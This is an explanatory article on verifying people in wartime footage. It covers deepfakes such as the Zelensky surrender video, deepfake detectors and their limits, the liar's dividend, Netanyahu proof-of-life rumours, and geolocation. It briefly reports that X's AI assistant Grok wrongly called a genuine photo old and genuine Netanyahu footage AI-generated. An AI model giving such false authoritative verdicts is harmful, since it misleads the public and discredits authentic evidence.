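# Identifying people in wartime photos and videos as a check on disinformation

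## What a wartime image claims and who checks it

Identifying people in wartime photos and videos means working out who appears in them and checking what others have said about those people. Journalists, fact-checkers, human rights groups, prosecutors and volunteers all do this, because false stories about a war are often about a particular person, such as a president who seems to surrender, a soldier who is really an actor, or a wounded woman whom an embassy accuses of wearing make-up. Most of the work is open-source investigation, which uses publicly available material such as posted videos, satellite images, maps and social media profiles. Investigators compare faces, work out the place and time of a recording, and look for records that support or contradict an identification. These methods can lead them to name the wrong person, and even a correct identification can expose someone to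 harm.

### The claims in one video

In July 2018 a video began to circulate on social media in which men in military uniform march two women and two young children down a dirt road, blindfold them and shoot them. The Intercept (2018), the first outlet to publish the footage in full, attributed the killings to Cameroon's armed forces. The government dismissed such reports as "fake news". Anyone who accepts the attribution accepts several claims at once:

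- The recording is genuine: a camera captured these events, and nobody generated or altered the picture.
- It comes from a particular place and date, here northern Cameroon during the army's campaign against the armed group Boko Haram.
- The people in it are who the description says they are, whether that means "Cameroonian soldiers" or particular men with names.
- They are doing what the description says, which here means killing captives.

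The place, date and people shown in a video each need their own evidence. Columbia Journalism Review (2018) recounts how BBC reporters matched a mountain ridge in the background of one video to satellite images of an area near the Nigerian border, then used buildings and shadows to date the recording to between 20 March and 5 April 2015. Cameroon's government disputed who the people were, saying that its army carried different rifles and wore different camouflage. The reporters found that some Cameroonian troops do carry the Serbian-made rifle in the video, and that Facebook photos of soldiers in the region show the same camouflage pattern.

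Rifles and uniforms can link men to an army, but they don't reveal the men's names. The BBC named three of the gunmen, and The Intercept reported that all three were on the government's list of arrested soldiers. This match strongly supports the BBC's identifications if the BBC reached the names before it saw the list, but the article doesn't say whether it did. The government had announced the arrests in August, a month before the BBC published. According to the BBC's *Cameroon*, the government later acknowledged that its soldiers had carried out the killings.

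Identifying the men did not establish what each had done. In August 2020 a military court convicted five of the seven soldiers. It acquitted the other two, although both appear in the video, because "they watched the scene as others did the killings". Human Rights Watch (2020), which reported the verdict, objected that the court sat behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Even so, according to the verdict, a viewer who correctly recognised those two men and called them killers would have been wrong.

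Any of the claims can be false while the others hold. On 27 July 2026 a Russian military blogger posted footage of a Russian soldier raising a flag on the edge of Bilyi Kolodyaz, a settlement in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. The settlement is real, and a comparison with satellite images would have confirmed it. But Russian and Ukrainian observers noticed that the soldier had improbable proportions and vanished from the scene, and they concluded that somebody had altered the video with AI. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) reports at least 35 suspected videos of this kind between June and August 2026. It warns that geolocation, or finding where an image was taken, cannot authenticate such clips because their makers start from real views of the place.

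### Four common deceptions

A simple way to mislead people about a war is to put a new caption on old footage. In October 2026 social media users shared a video of a large fire as a "major strike" on an oil facility in Israel. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, traced it to a market fire in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, in August 2020 (*Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel*, 2026). It had already written about the same clip twice. Fact-checkers often catch these cases with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. PolitiFact (2026) recommended the method in March, when footage of a 2015 explosion in the Chinese city of Tianjin resurfaced during the war between Iran and the US and Israel. When a recycled clip shows people, the new caption links them to a war they may have had no part in.

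Staged footage shows real people acting. In March 2023, pro-Russian accounts and Russia's foreign ministry circulated a dashcam video in which two men in Ukrainian uniform stop a Russian-speaking woman, and one of them insults her and fires into the air. Bellingcat's *How Online Investigators Proved Video of Ukrainian Soldiers Harassing Woman was Staged* (2023) explains how volunteers debunked the video. The group GeoConfirmed traced the scene to a crossroads south-east of Donetsk, about 30 kilometres behind the front line, where a Ukrainian convoy could not plausibly have been driving because Russian forces had occupied the area since 2014. A subscriber to a Telegram channel then photographed the site, and the tree branches matched those in the video. The foreign ministry removed its post without comment. The investigators discredited the video without identifying the two men.

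AI-generated footage can put a real person's face in a scene that was never filmed. In November 2025 a clip of a weeping Ukrainian "conscript" spread in a dozen languages. He says that he is 23 and on his way to Chasiv Yar, a city on the front. *Videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers are fake* (2025), by the German international broadcaster DW, points out that his helmet does not match Ukrainian equipment and that Ukraine conscripts men only from the age of 25. DW also ran a face search, which compares an unknown face with a large collection of faces to find people who resemble it. The search led to a Russian video streamer from St Petersburg, whose face had been used although nobody was filmed in the military vehicle. The same TikTok account had also used the face of Aleksei Gubanov, an exiled critic of Vladimir Putin, who told DW he had "absolutely no connection" to the clips.

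Footage like this is a deepfake, meaning audio, an image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The best-known wartime case is the 2022 video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, seems to tell his troops to lay down their arms. Exposing such clips does not stop them circulating. The weeping conscript was back on X in August 2026, and Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help* (2026) debunked the clip again. An AI detector rated it 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated, but the American fact-checking site also cited the conscription age and found a copy from November 2025. These extra checks were prudent, because detection software sometimes misses changes that a trained observer can see, as analysts at the Institute for the Study of War noted. Of the 35 flag videos they suspected,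 software gave a high-confidence verdict of AI alteration on at least 10.

The opposite deception is to dismiss genuine footage as fake. During the 2026 war with Iran, social media users claimed that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had six fingers in a clip. They speculated that an Iranian strike had killed or wounded him and that Israel was using an AI double to hide it. Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?* that the clip was real and that one post citing the extra finger drew nearly five million views.

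Marianna Vyshemirsky lacked a prime minister's means of answering claims about her. A photograph showed her, heavily pregnant and with blood on her forehead, leaving a bombed maternity hospital in Mariupol in March 2022. According to CBS News, the Russian embassy in London claimed that she had played several pregnant women in pictures of the attack, and remarked on her "very realistic make-up". She did run a beauty blog, so the story included a true detail. The BBC's *Marianna Vyshemirsky* reports that she received hate from both sides.

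The "liar's dividend" is researchers' term for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine footage as fake. Cameroon's government sought it in 2018 by calling a genuine video "fake news". In March 2026, anlen and Alimardani (2026) described people using technical-looking analyses during the Iran war, such as a supposed heatmap of a photograph, to discredit authentic evidence.

### Checking, finding and publishing a name

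People often speak of "identifying" someone in an image when they mean one of three different acts. They carry different risks.

Checking an identity means testing a name that somebody has already supplied. To check whether the man at a press conference is Netanyahu, for example, an investigator can compare the footage with pictures that certainly show him. This is face comparison, a one-to-one test of whether two images show the same person. The investigator can err by accepting an impostor or a fabrication, or by rejecting the real person. People who believed the embassy about Vyshemirsky made the second error. Checking a head of government exposes nobody, since the name is already public, but confirming a private person's name makes it more useful to anyone who wants to harm them.

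Identification in the strict sense means finding an unknown person's name from their face alone. It usually requires a face search across a gallery, the collection of faces that the software looks through, and the software can return lookalikes even when the right person is not in the gallery. Each added face brings another chance of a false match, so an error rate that looks negligible for a single comparison can produce many wrong names across millions of faces. The Insider's *Logging a war*, a survey from the spring of 2022, put the collection of the American company Clearview AI at about 20 billion photos taken from social media, and reported that the company had created more than 200 free accounts for five Ukrainian government agencies. A false match names someone who had nothing to do with the event, but the investigator still has time to find the mistake while the name is private.

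Publishing the name ends that protection, and it can do harm even when the name is correct. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's interior ministry ran a site called "Look for Your Own", which showed dead and captured Russian soldiers with their names and sometimes their home towns. Ukraine's volunteer "IT Army" released a video about using face recognition to name dead soldiers and contact their relatives. The Insider also describes a project that posted the personal details of 69 people who had sent parcels, allegedly of looted goods, from Belarus and Russia. The project did not explain how it had obtained the information, so readers could not judge whether the names were right. Such posts can amount to doxxing, which means publishing a person's identity or private details without consent in a way that exposes them to harm. The BBC also published names in the Cameroon case, but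 few would object to its naming men whom the state had already arrested over the killing of women and children.

An investigator can stop at any point. The volunteers who exposed the dashcam video did not need a name. DW needed a face search to show where the conscript's face came from, and it then chose to publish the streamer's name. That choice is defensible because he has more than 1.3 million followers on the streaming site Twitch and naming him let readers repeat the check. But people online later suggested that he was involved in the clips, and DW left that question open. The case for publishing the name would have been much weaker if the face had belonged to a private person, because it would have been enough to say that the face was someone else's.

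### Who does the work

Much of today's field grew out of the war in Syria. In 2012 Eliot Higgins, an office worker in Leicester, England, began studying YouTube videos of the fighting in his spare time, examining serial numbers and measuring exploded bombs. He blogged the results under the name Brown Moses. His early findings included the Syrian air force's use of cluster munitions, according to the Reuters Institute's *Eliot Higgins*.

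The method faced its hardest test after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, in August 2013. The American reporter Seymour Hersh, citing an unnamed intelligence consultant, suggested that rebels might be responsible. Images Higgins had collected of the weapons in use indicated that the rockets came from the government's arsenal. al-bab's *How Bellingcat is transforming investigative journalism*, an openly admiring account, treats the dispute as a clash of methods. Readers could examine Higgins's evidence but had to take Hersh's source on trust.

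Higgins launched Bellingcat in 2014 with a Kickstarter campaign, which the trade-press report *Brown Moses launches open-source investigations site* announced the same day. The name comes from the fable of the mice who plan to hang a bell on a cat. In *Becoming Bellingcat*, Higgins prefers "online open source investigation" to the common label OSINT, short for open source intelligence, because OSINT comes from government agencies that work in secret. The book also describes how the group turned to identifying people. In 2018 British police published pictures of two Russians they suspected of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal. Bellingcat had little more than the faces and two assumed names, but it identified the men within days.

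Newsrooms adopted the techniques. In ISOJ's *Using OSINT and SOCMINT for war coverage, investigative reporting and fact checking*, the transcript of a 2024 conference panel, Marc Perkins of the BBC World Service recalls that Higgins trained about ten of its staff, who went on to build an open-source documentary team. The New York Times and The Washington Post have their own visual teams. Bellingcat was one source of the techniques, but Haley Willis of the New York Times told the panel that many of them developed in human rights investigation, where they were used for long reports and legal cases that few people read.

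Human rights groups still do much of this work. Amnesty International did early research on the Cameroon video, and the Syrian Archive has preserved more than 3.5 million videos, many of the kind that platforms delete for being violent.

Fact-checkers work faster and on smaller questions, usually whether one viral post is true. By late 2025, one EU-funded network had published more than 2,000 articles on the Ukraine war, according to *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*, an AFP report in Prothom Alo. Fact-checkers also have to defend real pictures. The EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes how the fact-checking desk of the Spanish broadcaster RTVE had to confirm that a photograph of the Iran war was genuine after Grok, the AI assistant built into X, kept describing it as old for hours.

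Prosecutors need far more evidence than newsrooms do, because they must tie a particular person to a crime and often prove what a commander intended. Bill Wiley, who directs an organisation that builds war-crimes cases, told reporters in 2022 that 99 per cent of the footage then coming out of Ukraine was useless for criminal proceedings. The Berkeley Protocol, which the Human Rights Center at Berkeley and the United Nations released in 2020, sets out how to collect open-source material so that courts can use it.

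Volunteers do much of the geolocation, and the checks on their work vary. For its record of harm to civilians in Ukraine, Bellingcat looked for 15 to 20 people from its online community, vetted them and had them sign confidentiality agreements. Staff investigators then reviewed each entry before adding it to a dataset that held more than 1,500 incidents by 2024. A volunteer working alone can post a name as soon as a face search returns one, without any such review.

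## Is this really the president? Testing footage of known people

Footage of a head of state usually comes with a name attached, so investigators need to check whether the person really said or did what it shows. This should be one of the easier checks in a war, because the face is familiar, hours of genuine recordings exist for comparison, and the person can usually respond. In March 2022, Zelensky answered a fake video of his surrender within hours by posting a real one. Four years later, Netanyahu also posted real videos to counter rumours of his death, but many people online dismissed them as fakes.

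### The surrender video of 16 March 2022

On 2 March 2022, six days into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications warned on Facebook that a fake video of Zelensky announcing a surrender might appear. The Decoder's *Possible Zelenskyy Deepfake* quotes the post, which described such a video as "created by machine learning algorithms" and almost impossible to tell from a real one. Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence also published a video about deepfakes that month.

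On 16 March, hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24 and ran a false message from Zelensky on its news ticker, urging Ukrainians to stop fighting and claiming that he had fled Kyiv. They also put a still from a fake video on the channel's website. *Russian War Report* (2022), a bulletin from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes a copy of the video that a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared. The file's metadata showed that it had been created only two hours before the upload.

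The video ran for about a minute. The man in it talked of difficult decisions, announced his resignation and told soldiers to go home to their families because the defence had failed. The lips roughly matched the words, and The Decoder found the facial expressions convincing. But the head looked glued to the neck, the light on the face differed from the light on the body, and the voice was choppy and had the wrong accent. Ukrainians made fun of the video.

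Minutes after Ukraine 24 reported the hack, Zelensky posted his own video. He called the fake a childish provocation and suggested that Russian soldiers lay down their arms instead. Kyiv Independent's *Russia hacked Ukraine TV channel, broadcasted fake ‘statement’ from Zelensky* (2022), stamped 2.17 p.m. that day, already reports his reply. Meta removed the clip from Facebook and alerted other companies, YouTube deleted uploads, and Twitter took down copies posted to deceive, but users of the Russian network VKontakte kept promoting it. Ukraine 24 blamed "enemy hackers", but nobody had established who made the fake when WIRED's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022) appeared the next day.

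These responses came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects. Removing the video limited copies, except on VKontakte. The video's poor quality clearly helped, but a case from Myanmar suggests that poor quality alone would not have been enough. In 2021 a video circulated there in which a detained former minister seemed to say that he had given cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the army had deposed. His face and voice were so distorted that many people suspected a fake. Technical analysis did not settle the matter, and the former minister could not speak as freely as Zelensky, or to as large an audience. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation that specialises in verifying video, drew the comparison for WIRED.

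Zelensky's reply therefore looks like the decisive step. The warning of 2 March probably made it more effective, since Ukrainians had already heard the explanation he gave. The reply did not persuade everyone. DFRLab found commenters in Russia who guessed that Zelensky had posted the surrender video in desperation and then changed his mind.

Nobody needed a face search, because the supposed speaker, Zelensky, was known and could respond himself. Even a face comparison could have been misleading, since the forger had copied his face and a good enough copy would match.

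### A detector for one man

A denial works only if the person is free to give one and people believe it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Matyáš Boháček, then at a secondary school in Prague, looked for a test that did not depend on Zelensky's word. General detectors, which look for signs of forgery in any video, were little help. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) reports that the winning program from a detection contest with a million dollars in prizes was 1.7 per cent accurate on the surrender video.

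They modelled the way Zelensky moves and speaks instead. The method starts from the observation that people combine movements in habitual ways. Barack Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. The final version of the model, which Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, describe, works like this:

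1. The researchers collected 506 minutes of genuine footage of Zelensky in four settings: public addresses, press briefings, a bunker and an armchair. They cut it into overlapping ten-second segments.
2. In each segment, software tracked 40 features. Twenty describe the face and head, 12 give the positions of the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and eight describe the sound of the voice.
3. They calculated how strongly each feature moves together with every other one. Forty features make (40 × 39)/2 = 780 pairs, so each segment becomes a list of 780 correlations.
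4. They trained a classifier on genuine segments alone. It draws a boundary around Zelensky's usual patterns and treats anything outside as an impostor, so it needs no examples of fakes.

The most distinctive pair was the right elbow and right shoulder, because Zelensky tends to gesture with his left arm while his right hangs at his side. A forger would have to copy that habit as well as his face.

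Combining facial features, gestures and voice worked better than using any one of them. With the classifier set to accept 95 per cent of genuine segments, facial features alone caught 19 per cent of the segments from three lip-sync fakes that the researchers had commissioned, and gestures alone caught 15 per cent. A lip-sync fake changes only the mouth in genuine footage, so most of the movement in it is Zelensky's. Face and gestures together caught 96 per cent, and adding the voice raised this to 100 per cent. Even when set to accept 99.9 per cent of genuine segments, the full model also rejected every segment of the surrender video, as well as footage of seven other public figures and 250 people from a research dataset.

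These perfect scores rest on weak evidence. All the fake footage of Zelensky came from four videos totaling three minutes. The researchers cut the 506 minutes of genuine footage into 157,746 segments, with a new one starting about every fifth of a second, and each shares nearly all its frames with the next. They then divided the segments at random between training and testing, so the classifier was tested on near-copies of its training material. The result therefore doesn't show how well it would classify a genuine speech in a new setting, and the researchers warned in their earlier paper that mannerisms change with context. They also found that the method needs at least eight hours of authentic video of each person.

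### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

In the earlier paper, Boháček and Farid expected the combination of face and gestures to stay reliable "for at least a few years". They reasoned that forgers concentrated on faces and voices and had trouble with hands, and that software of the time generated only one or a few frames at once. Those conditions no longer hold. Tools such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 can generate highly realistic video in minutes, and viewers can no longer count on a badly attached head to reveal a fake. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers presented deepfakes to participants as authentic. The participants accepted them as real, and neither their brain activity nor their eye movements differed between real and fake clips.

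Newer person-specific detectors need far less footage of the person being checked. Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *CUPID* that the older approach requires a separate model for every individual. The newer approach trains one model on genuine videos of many people, so that it learns what distinguishes one person from another. An investigator then gives the model some authentic recordings of, say, a president, and it measures how far a suspect video departs from them. CUPID can also mark the parts of the face that deviate most, so a fact-checker has more than a score to examine.

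The same Milan group published a second detector in October 2026, in *MOTIF* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026). It fits a three-dimensional face model to each frame, describes the face's shape, expression and position with 150 numbers, and follows how these change over three seconds. A separate part tracks the lips. The group reports results as AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen real video as more genuine than a randomly chosen fake. Guessing yields 50 per cent. They tested each detector on four collections of fakes, first at high quality and then after the heavy compression typical of social media platforms.

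| Detector | Type | High quality | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTIF | Person-specific | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| ID-Reveal | Person-specific | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| LipForensics | General | 95.2% | 70.4% |
| RealForensics | General | 91.4% | 69.6% |

The best general detector scored highest on clean files but fell by almost 25 points on compressed ones, because compression destroys the faint traces it relies on. The shape and movement of a face survive compression better. This matters for war footage, which has often been reposted several times on Telegram and X before it reaches a fact-checker.

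Even MOTIF did badly on some lip-sync fakes. It scored 63.7 per cent on those in one collection, not far above guessing, but 97.2 per cent on fakes made with the same program in another. A forger who wants to show a president announcing a surrender could well use this technique, changing only the words and the mouth in a genuine address. The test fakes came from tools that swap, animate or lip-sync faces, not from generators that produce a whole scene, so the scores are little guide to how well MOTIF would detect fully generated scenes.

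Detectors' scores tend to fall further on fakes that people have actually used in politics. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from social media, including real ones that people had wrongly called deepfakes. The best detector from a university or government reached an AUC of 73.67 per cent on the videos. Paid tools did better but also struggled. The material was often low-resolution, which makes it a better guide to viral clips than laboratory data, but it was mostly American, so it may not be a better guide to clips from Ukraine or Iran. In earlier tests on deepfakes that circulated in 2024, no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy, according to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

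A single score from one of these programs can therefore justify a closer look at a leader's video, but it is too weak to settle whether a president has surrendered.

### Channels, diaries and digital signatures

Stronger evidence often lies outside the picture. The simplest check is whether the video appears where the leader normally publishes. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* points out that the surrender video never appeared on Zelensky's own pages or the government's, where his real addresses were published. A checker has to open the official account, because screenshots are easy to forge. During the Iran war, an X account called "The Kremlin" shared what looked like a post from Netanyahu's office admitting that it was trying to contact him. The office had published no such post.

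A video's appearance on an official account shows who published it, but not that a camera recorded it. In July 2026 Netanyahu himself posted an AI-made video mocking his political opponent Gadi Eisenkot. Fox (2026), in *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot’s fallen son*, reports that many viewers thought a figure in the video resembled Eisenkot's son, who was killed in Gaza.

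A video of a leader can be checked against the leader's schedule, which is harder for a forger to control. Malashenko (2022), in *Fact Check*, compared the surrender video with Zelensky's public record for the same day. Zelensky had spoken online with the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, met three visiting heads of government and addressed the US Congress, and none of his speeches that day mentioned surrender. Russia's president did not announce a Ukrainian capitulation either, though he would almost certainly have publicised one. Live conversation is also good evidence, but people can fake it. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each held a long video call with an impostor who appeared to be Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv.

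Some footage said to show a leader is real but shows someone else. A blurry clip that appeared in October 2026 seemed to show an attack on Netanyahu the day after Israel's election. Lead Stories found that the victim was Ahmed Dogan, a Bulgarian politician, and that the attack took place in 2013. Finding the original video answered the question, whereas a deepfake detector would not have helped because the recording is real.

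The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is developing metadata that records how an image or video was made and edited. A digital signature protects this record and makes later changes to the file detectable. If this were used consistently, a president's office could sign its addresses and anyone could check the signature. But most real war footage has no such record, and copying or re-uploading a file can remove it, so a missing signature doesn't prove that footage is fake. Lin and colleagues also worry about the opposite mistake: when platforms label some AI content, users may assume that anything without a label is trustworthy.

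Checking for the watermarks that AI companies embed in what their tools generate can likewise expose a fake, but a negative result leaves the question open. The same is true of any check for the output of one company's tools, which could miss images made with another company's software or with an open model that adds no watermark. In October 2026 a picture spread of Netanyahu in front of a whiteboard with a plan involving Spain. According to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), an online tool attributed the image to OpenAI's software. The fact-checkers also looked for news reports of such a photograph and found none. In November Lead Stories traced a picture of Netanyahu embracing two leading American Democrats to an OpenAI tool as well.

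Platforms can also search uploads for a person's face. YouTube opened a likeness-detection tool to creators in its partner programme in October 2025. A creator supplies an identity document and a short video of their face, and the tool lists uploads that seem to show it, so that they can request the removal of AI-made ones. This could alert a public figure to a fake spreading on an obscure channel. But the tool can also match genuine news footage, so someone still has to judge whether each clip is real. People can also use the tool to complain about embarrassing but genuine footage, and the platform has to distinguish those complaints from justified ones.

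### The liar's dividend

Investigators use all these tests to catch fakes, but they also need them to defend genuine footage against the liar's dividend. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, described the problem in a 2019 article on deepfakes. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a liar can easily dismiss a real recording as fake, and others then have to prove that it is authentic. Farid predicted after the surrender video that some viewers would wonder whether Zelensky's next television appearance was real. By that summer, people were claiming that President Joe Biden's video addresses were deepfakes that concealed his death or incapacity.

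*The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments on whether politicians benefit from falsely calling scandals misinformation. More than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then saw different responses from the politician. When participants had read about the scandal, false claims of misinformation raised support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence. These claims were largely ineffective when participants had video evidence.

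The result suggests that participants in these experiments still believed what they saw on video. That may have changed, since the study predates the video generators in wide use by 2026. Each survey participant also sees only one claim and one denial, whereas on social media a denial comes with thousands of supporting comments, home-made analyses and sometimes a verdict from an AI assistant.

### Netanyahu's proof of life

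During the war with Iran, rumours that Netanyahu was dead began with a false report about his brother on 9 March 2026 and grew when he missed a cabinet meeting two days later. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces the claim about six fingers to a single frame of genuine video from his first press briefing of the war, on 12 March.

The full recording of Netanyahu's briefing showed five fingers on each hand. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, attributes the apparent sixth finger to a shadow, and Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, attributes it to the bulge of the palm below the little finger. Netanyahu had answered reporters' questions over a video link and several news organisations had covered the briefing, which was better evidence that the footage was real than the number of fingers. X's assistant Grok nevertheless told users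 that the footage was AI-generated.

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem in which he ordered coffee, joked about the rumours and held up both hands. Viewers then questioned the video because they thought the coffee should have spilled and read a screen on the counter as showing the year 2024. The next day he posted a video of himself chatting with people outdoors. Viewers were suspicious of a ring that seemed to vanish from his finger, which was almost certainly an effect of compression or dropped frames. X users labelled the video fake through Community Notes, which lets them add context to posts.

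Professionals tested the café video more thoroughly than almost any clip of the war:

- Tuquero compared the room with a video that a design studio had posted in September 2025. The beams and shelves matched.
- The café published its own pictures of the visit.
- GetReal Security, a company that Farid co-founded, examined the sound and pictures and found no sign of AI.
- Two researchers at Northwestern University had mixed results from their analysis, but they established that the screen showed a date in 2026.
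- Witness passed the video to three independent expert teams, who used tools for detecting face swaps, lip-syncing and unnatural movement. All three found no significant evidence of manipulation. Some tools had flagged the area around the cup, which the experts put down to the contrast between the cup and his jacket.

Mixed results are to be expected from detectors with the error rates described above. Anyone who wanted to believe the footage was fake could have quoted only the warnings around the cup. The café's pictures and the match with the older video deserve more weight because they are corroboration, meaning support from independent evidence. Faking the café's pictures would have required the owners to join the deception.

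This also helps to explain why Netanyahu's reply failed where Zelensky's had succeeded. In Fortune's *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*, Hetzner and Kahn (2022) estimated that perhaps only a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing deepfake, so few viewers had reason to suspect that Zelensky's answer was another one. By 2026 it was easy to suspect this, and because the rumour was that Netanyahu's own office was making the fakes, another video from that office could not refute it. On 17 March Netanyahu appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said that the US president had sent him to make sure that Netanyahu was all right. That was better evidence for anyone who trusted Washington, but people who suspected both governments could dismiss it too.

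Two days later a user on X claimed that a shirt cuff sticking out of Netanyahu's sleeve proved a speech was AI-made. Thompson explained that jacket sleeves ride up when a person stretches an arm, and that the government press office had broadcast the speech live.

It is harder to say how many people believed the rumour. A monitoring company counted 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that count can include jokes and rebuttals. The case also differs from the standard liar's dividend because Netanyahu wanted people to accept the footage, and doubt benefited those who wished him dead or wanted to embarrass Israel. In both cases, though, the doubter points to a supposed flaw in the picture and leaves others to explain it.

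Tal Hagin, an analyst specialising in open-source investigation, told Chowdhury that many users started from the conclusion and moved on to the next clue whenever somebody refuted the last one. He asks for more proof that a video is AI-generated if it comes from an official government account than if it is a random TikTok clip. That rule would have spared people the arguments over fingers and cuffs, but it favours people with official accounts, which witnesses to an air strike usually don't have. Human rights groups now have conflict footage authenticated in advance through Witness's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, because they assume that someone will call any damning recording AI-generated.

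## Establishing where and when footage was recorded

Investigators can test footage even when no official account supports it. They use geolocation to work out where it was recorded, by matching buildings in the picture to a map, and chronolocation to work out when, from shadows, weather, damage and similar clues. Neither method identifies the people shown, but together they limit who could have been there, and sometimes they are enough to show that an official account is false.

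### Matching a scene to a map

An investigator usually starts by looking for the earliest copy of a video. If that copy predates the war, the footage can't show the war. Full Fact's *Footage of 2015 fire shared with false claims*, for example, traces a clip said to show the "CIA headquarters" in Dubai burning after an Iranian strike to a 2015 apartment fire in neighbouring Sharjah. Even when no pre-war copy exists, the first upload may have a sharper picture than later ones, or comments from people who recognise the street. The online guide Exposing the Invisible suggests searching Telegram for videos from Ukraine to see who has been discussing them.

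The investigator next lists everything in the picture that might also appear on a map, such as landmarks, water or dense housing. Permanent features such as a minaret or a bend in the road are the most useful because they will still be there when a satellite passes over, whereas a market stall may not. Signs, vegetation and building styles then narrow the region, often to one country. A caption that names a town can narrow it much further, but the investigator has to test it, since it may be the false claim under investigation.

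Footage from a small town can be quick to locate. *Building expertise through UGC verification* is a first-person account of looking for a road and a mosque in Tiji, Libya. Satellite imagery showed only one major road through the town and one mosque on it. The minaret, the dome and a nearby wall were in the same positions as in the video, which gave the camera's likely position. The writer could then compare the rest of the video with the map.

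Locating footage shot in a city takes more work, because satellite images show buildings from above while the camera recorded them from the side. Investigators can find two objects that line up in the picture, such as a water tower directly in front of a chimney, and draw a line through both on the satellite image. The camera must have been somewhere on that line. A second pair of objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. Street-level photographs help with details that satellite images don't show, such as balconies and shop fronts. A mosque with one minaret would fit thousands of towns, so a match is stronger when more separate features agree in their positions. A missing feature can rule out a match, unless construction or bombing explains the difference.

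Someone else should then repeat the match between the footage and the location. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, people usually publish a match as a video frame beside a satellite image, with coloured boxes around the corresponding features. Readers can then compare the two themselves. A colleague who tries to locate the video without knowing the proposed spot provides a stronger check, because people who already know it tend to find matches there.

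### The killings outside El Fasher

In late October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, captured the city of El Fasher after a siege of more than 500 days. Videos of men shooting unarmed people soon appeared online, some recorded by fighters with what looked like RSF badges. Bellingcat's *Geolocating Darfur Killings of Those Escaping Al Fashir* analyses more than a dozen of these videos.

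The videos showed open ground with burning vehicles, an earth bank and a trench. The RSF had built the bank, or berm, around the city during the siege, so investigators could follow it on satellite images. Bellingcat compared the views from several cameras and mapped the killings to one spot more than seven kilometres outside the city. Satellite images of that spot showed burned vehicles in the same arrangement as in the videos, and clusters of dark shapes where the videos showed bodies. Bellingcat counted more than 80 bodies in the footage.

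The berm also helped date the footage. Satellite images indicate that the RSF built this section during August, so footage showing it finished can't be older than that. Fresh tyre tracks, which seemed to link the site with checkpoints along the berm, appeared in images after 27 October.

The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research organisation, geolocated some of the same videos. Its *El Fasher A Timeline of Violence Following the RSF Takeover* (2026) places executions at several sites near the berm on 27 October. The agreement shows that others can repeat the match, but it adds little independent evidence about the killings, because both groups worked partly from the same clips. The satellite images are better corroboration, since the people who posted the videos had no control over them. Lighthouse Reports' *The Killing Fields of El Fasher*, an investigation with Sudan War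 Monitor and Sky News, added interviews with sources on the ground.

According to the news site Geeska, researchers at Yale saw a cluster of objects near the berm in images from 31 October that was gone by 4 November, which raised fears that somebody was destroying evidence. An investigator whose first clear image dated from 4 November would have had much less to match against the footage.

### Telling the time from a shadow

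An upright object, its shadow and the ray of sunlight that passes over its top form a right-angled triangle. The tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon is therefore the object's height divided by the length of its shadow. For a 10-metre pole with a 17.3-metre shadow, this is 10/17.3 = 0.578, so the sun is about 30 degrees above the horizon. The investigator doesn't need the pole's real height, because measurements on a screen have the same proportions.

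On a given day the sun usually passes 30 degrees twice, once on its way up and once on its way down. If the place and date are known, this formula gives both times:

cos H = (sin a − sin φ × sin δ) / (cos φ × cos δ)

Here *a* is the sun's angle above the horizon, φ is the latitude of the place, and δ is the latitude at which the sun passes directly overhead on that date. H is the angle through which the Earth turns between the moment of the recording and solar noon, when the sun is highest.

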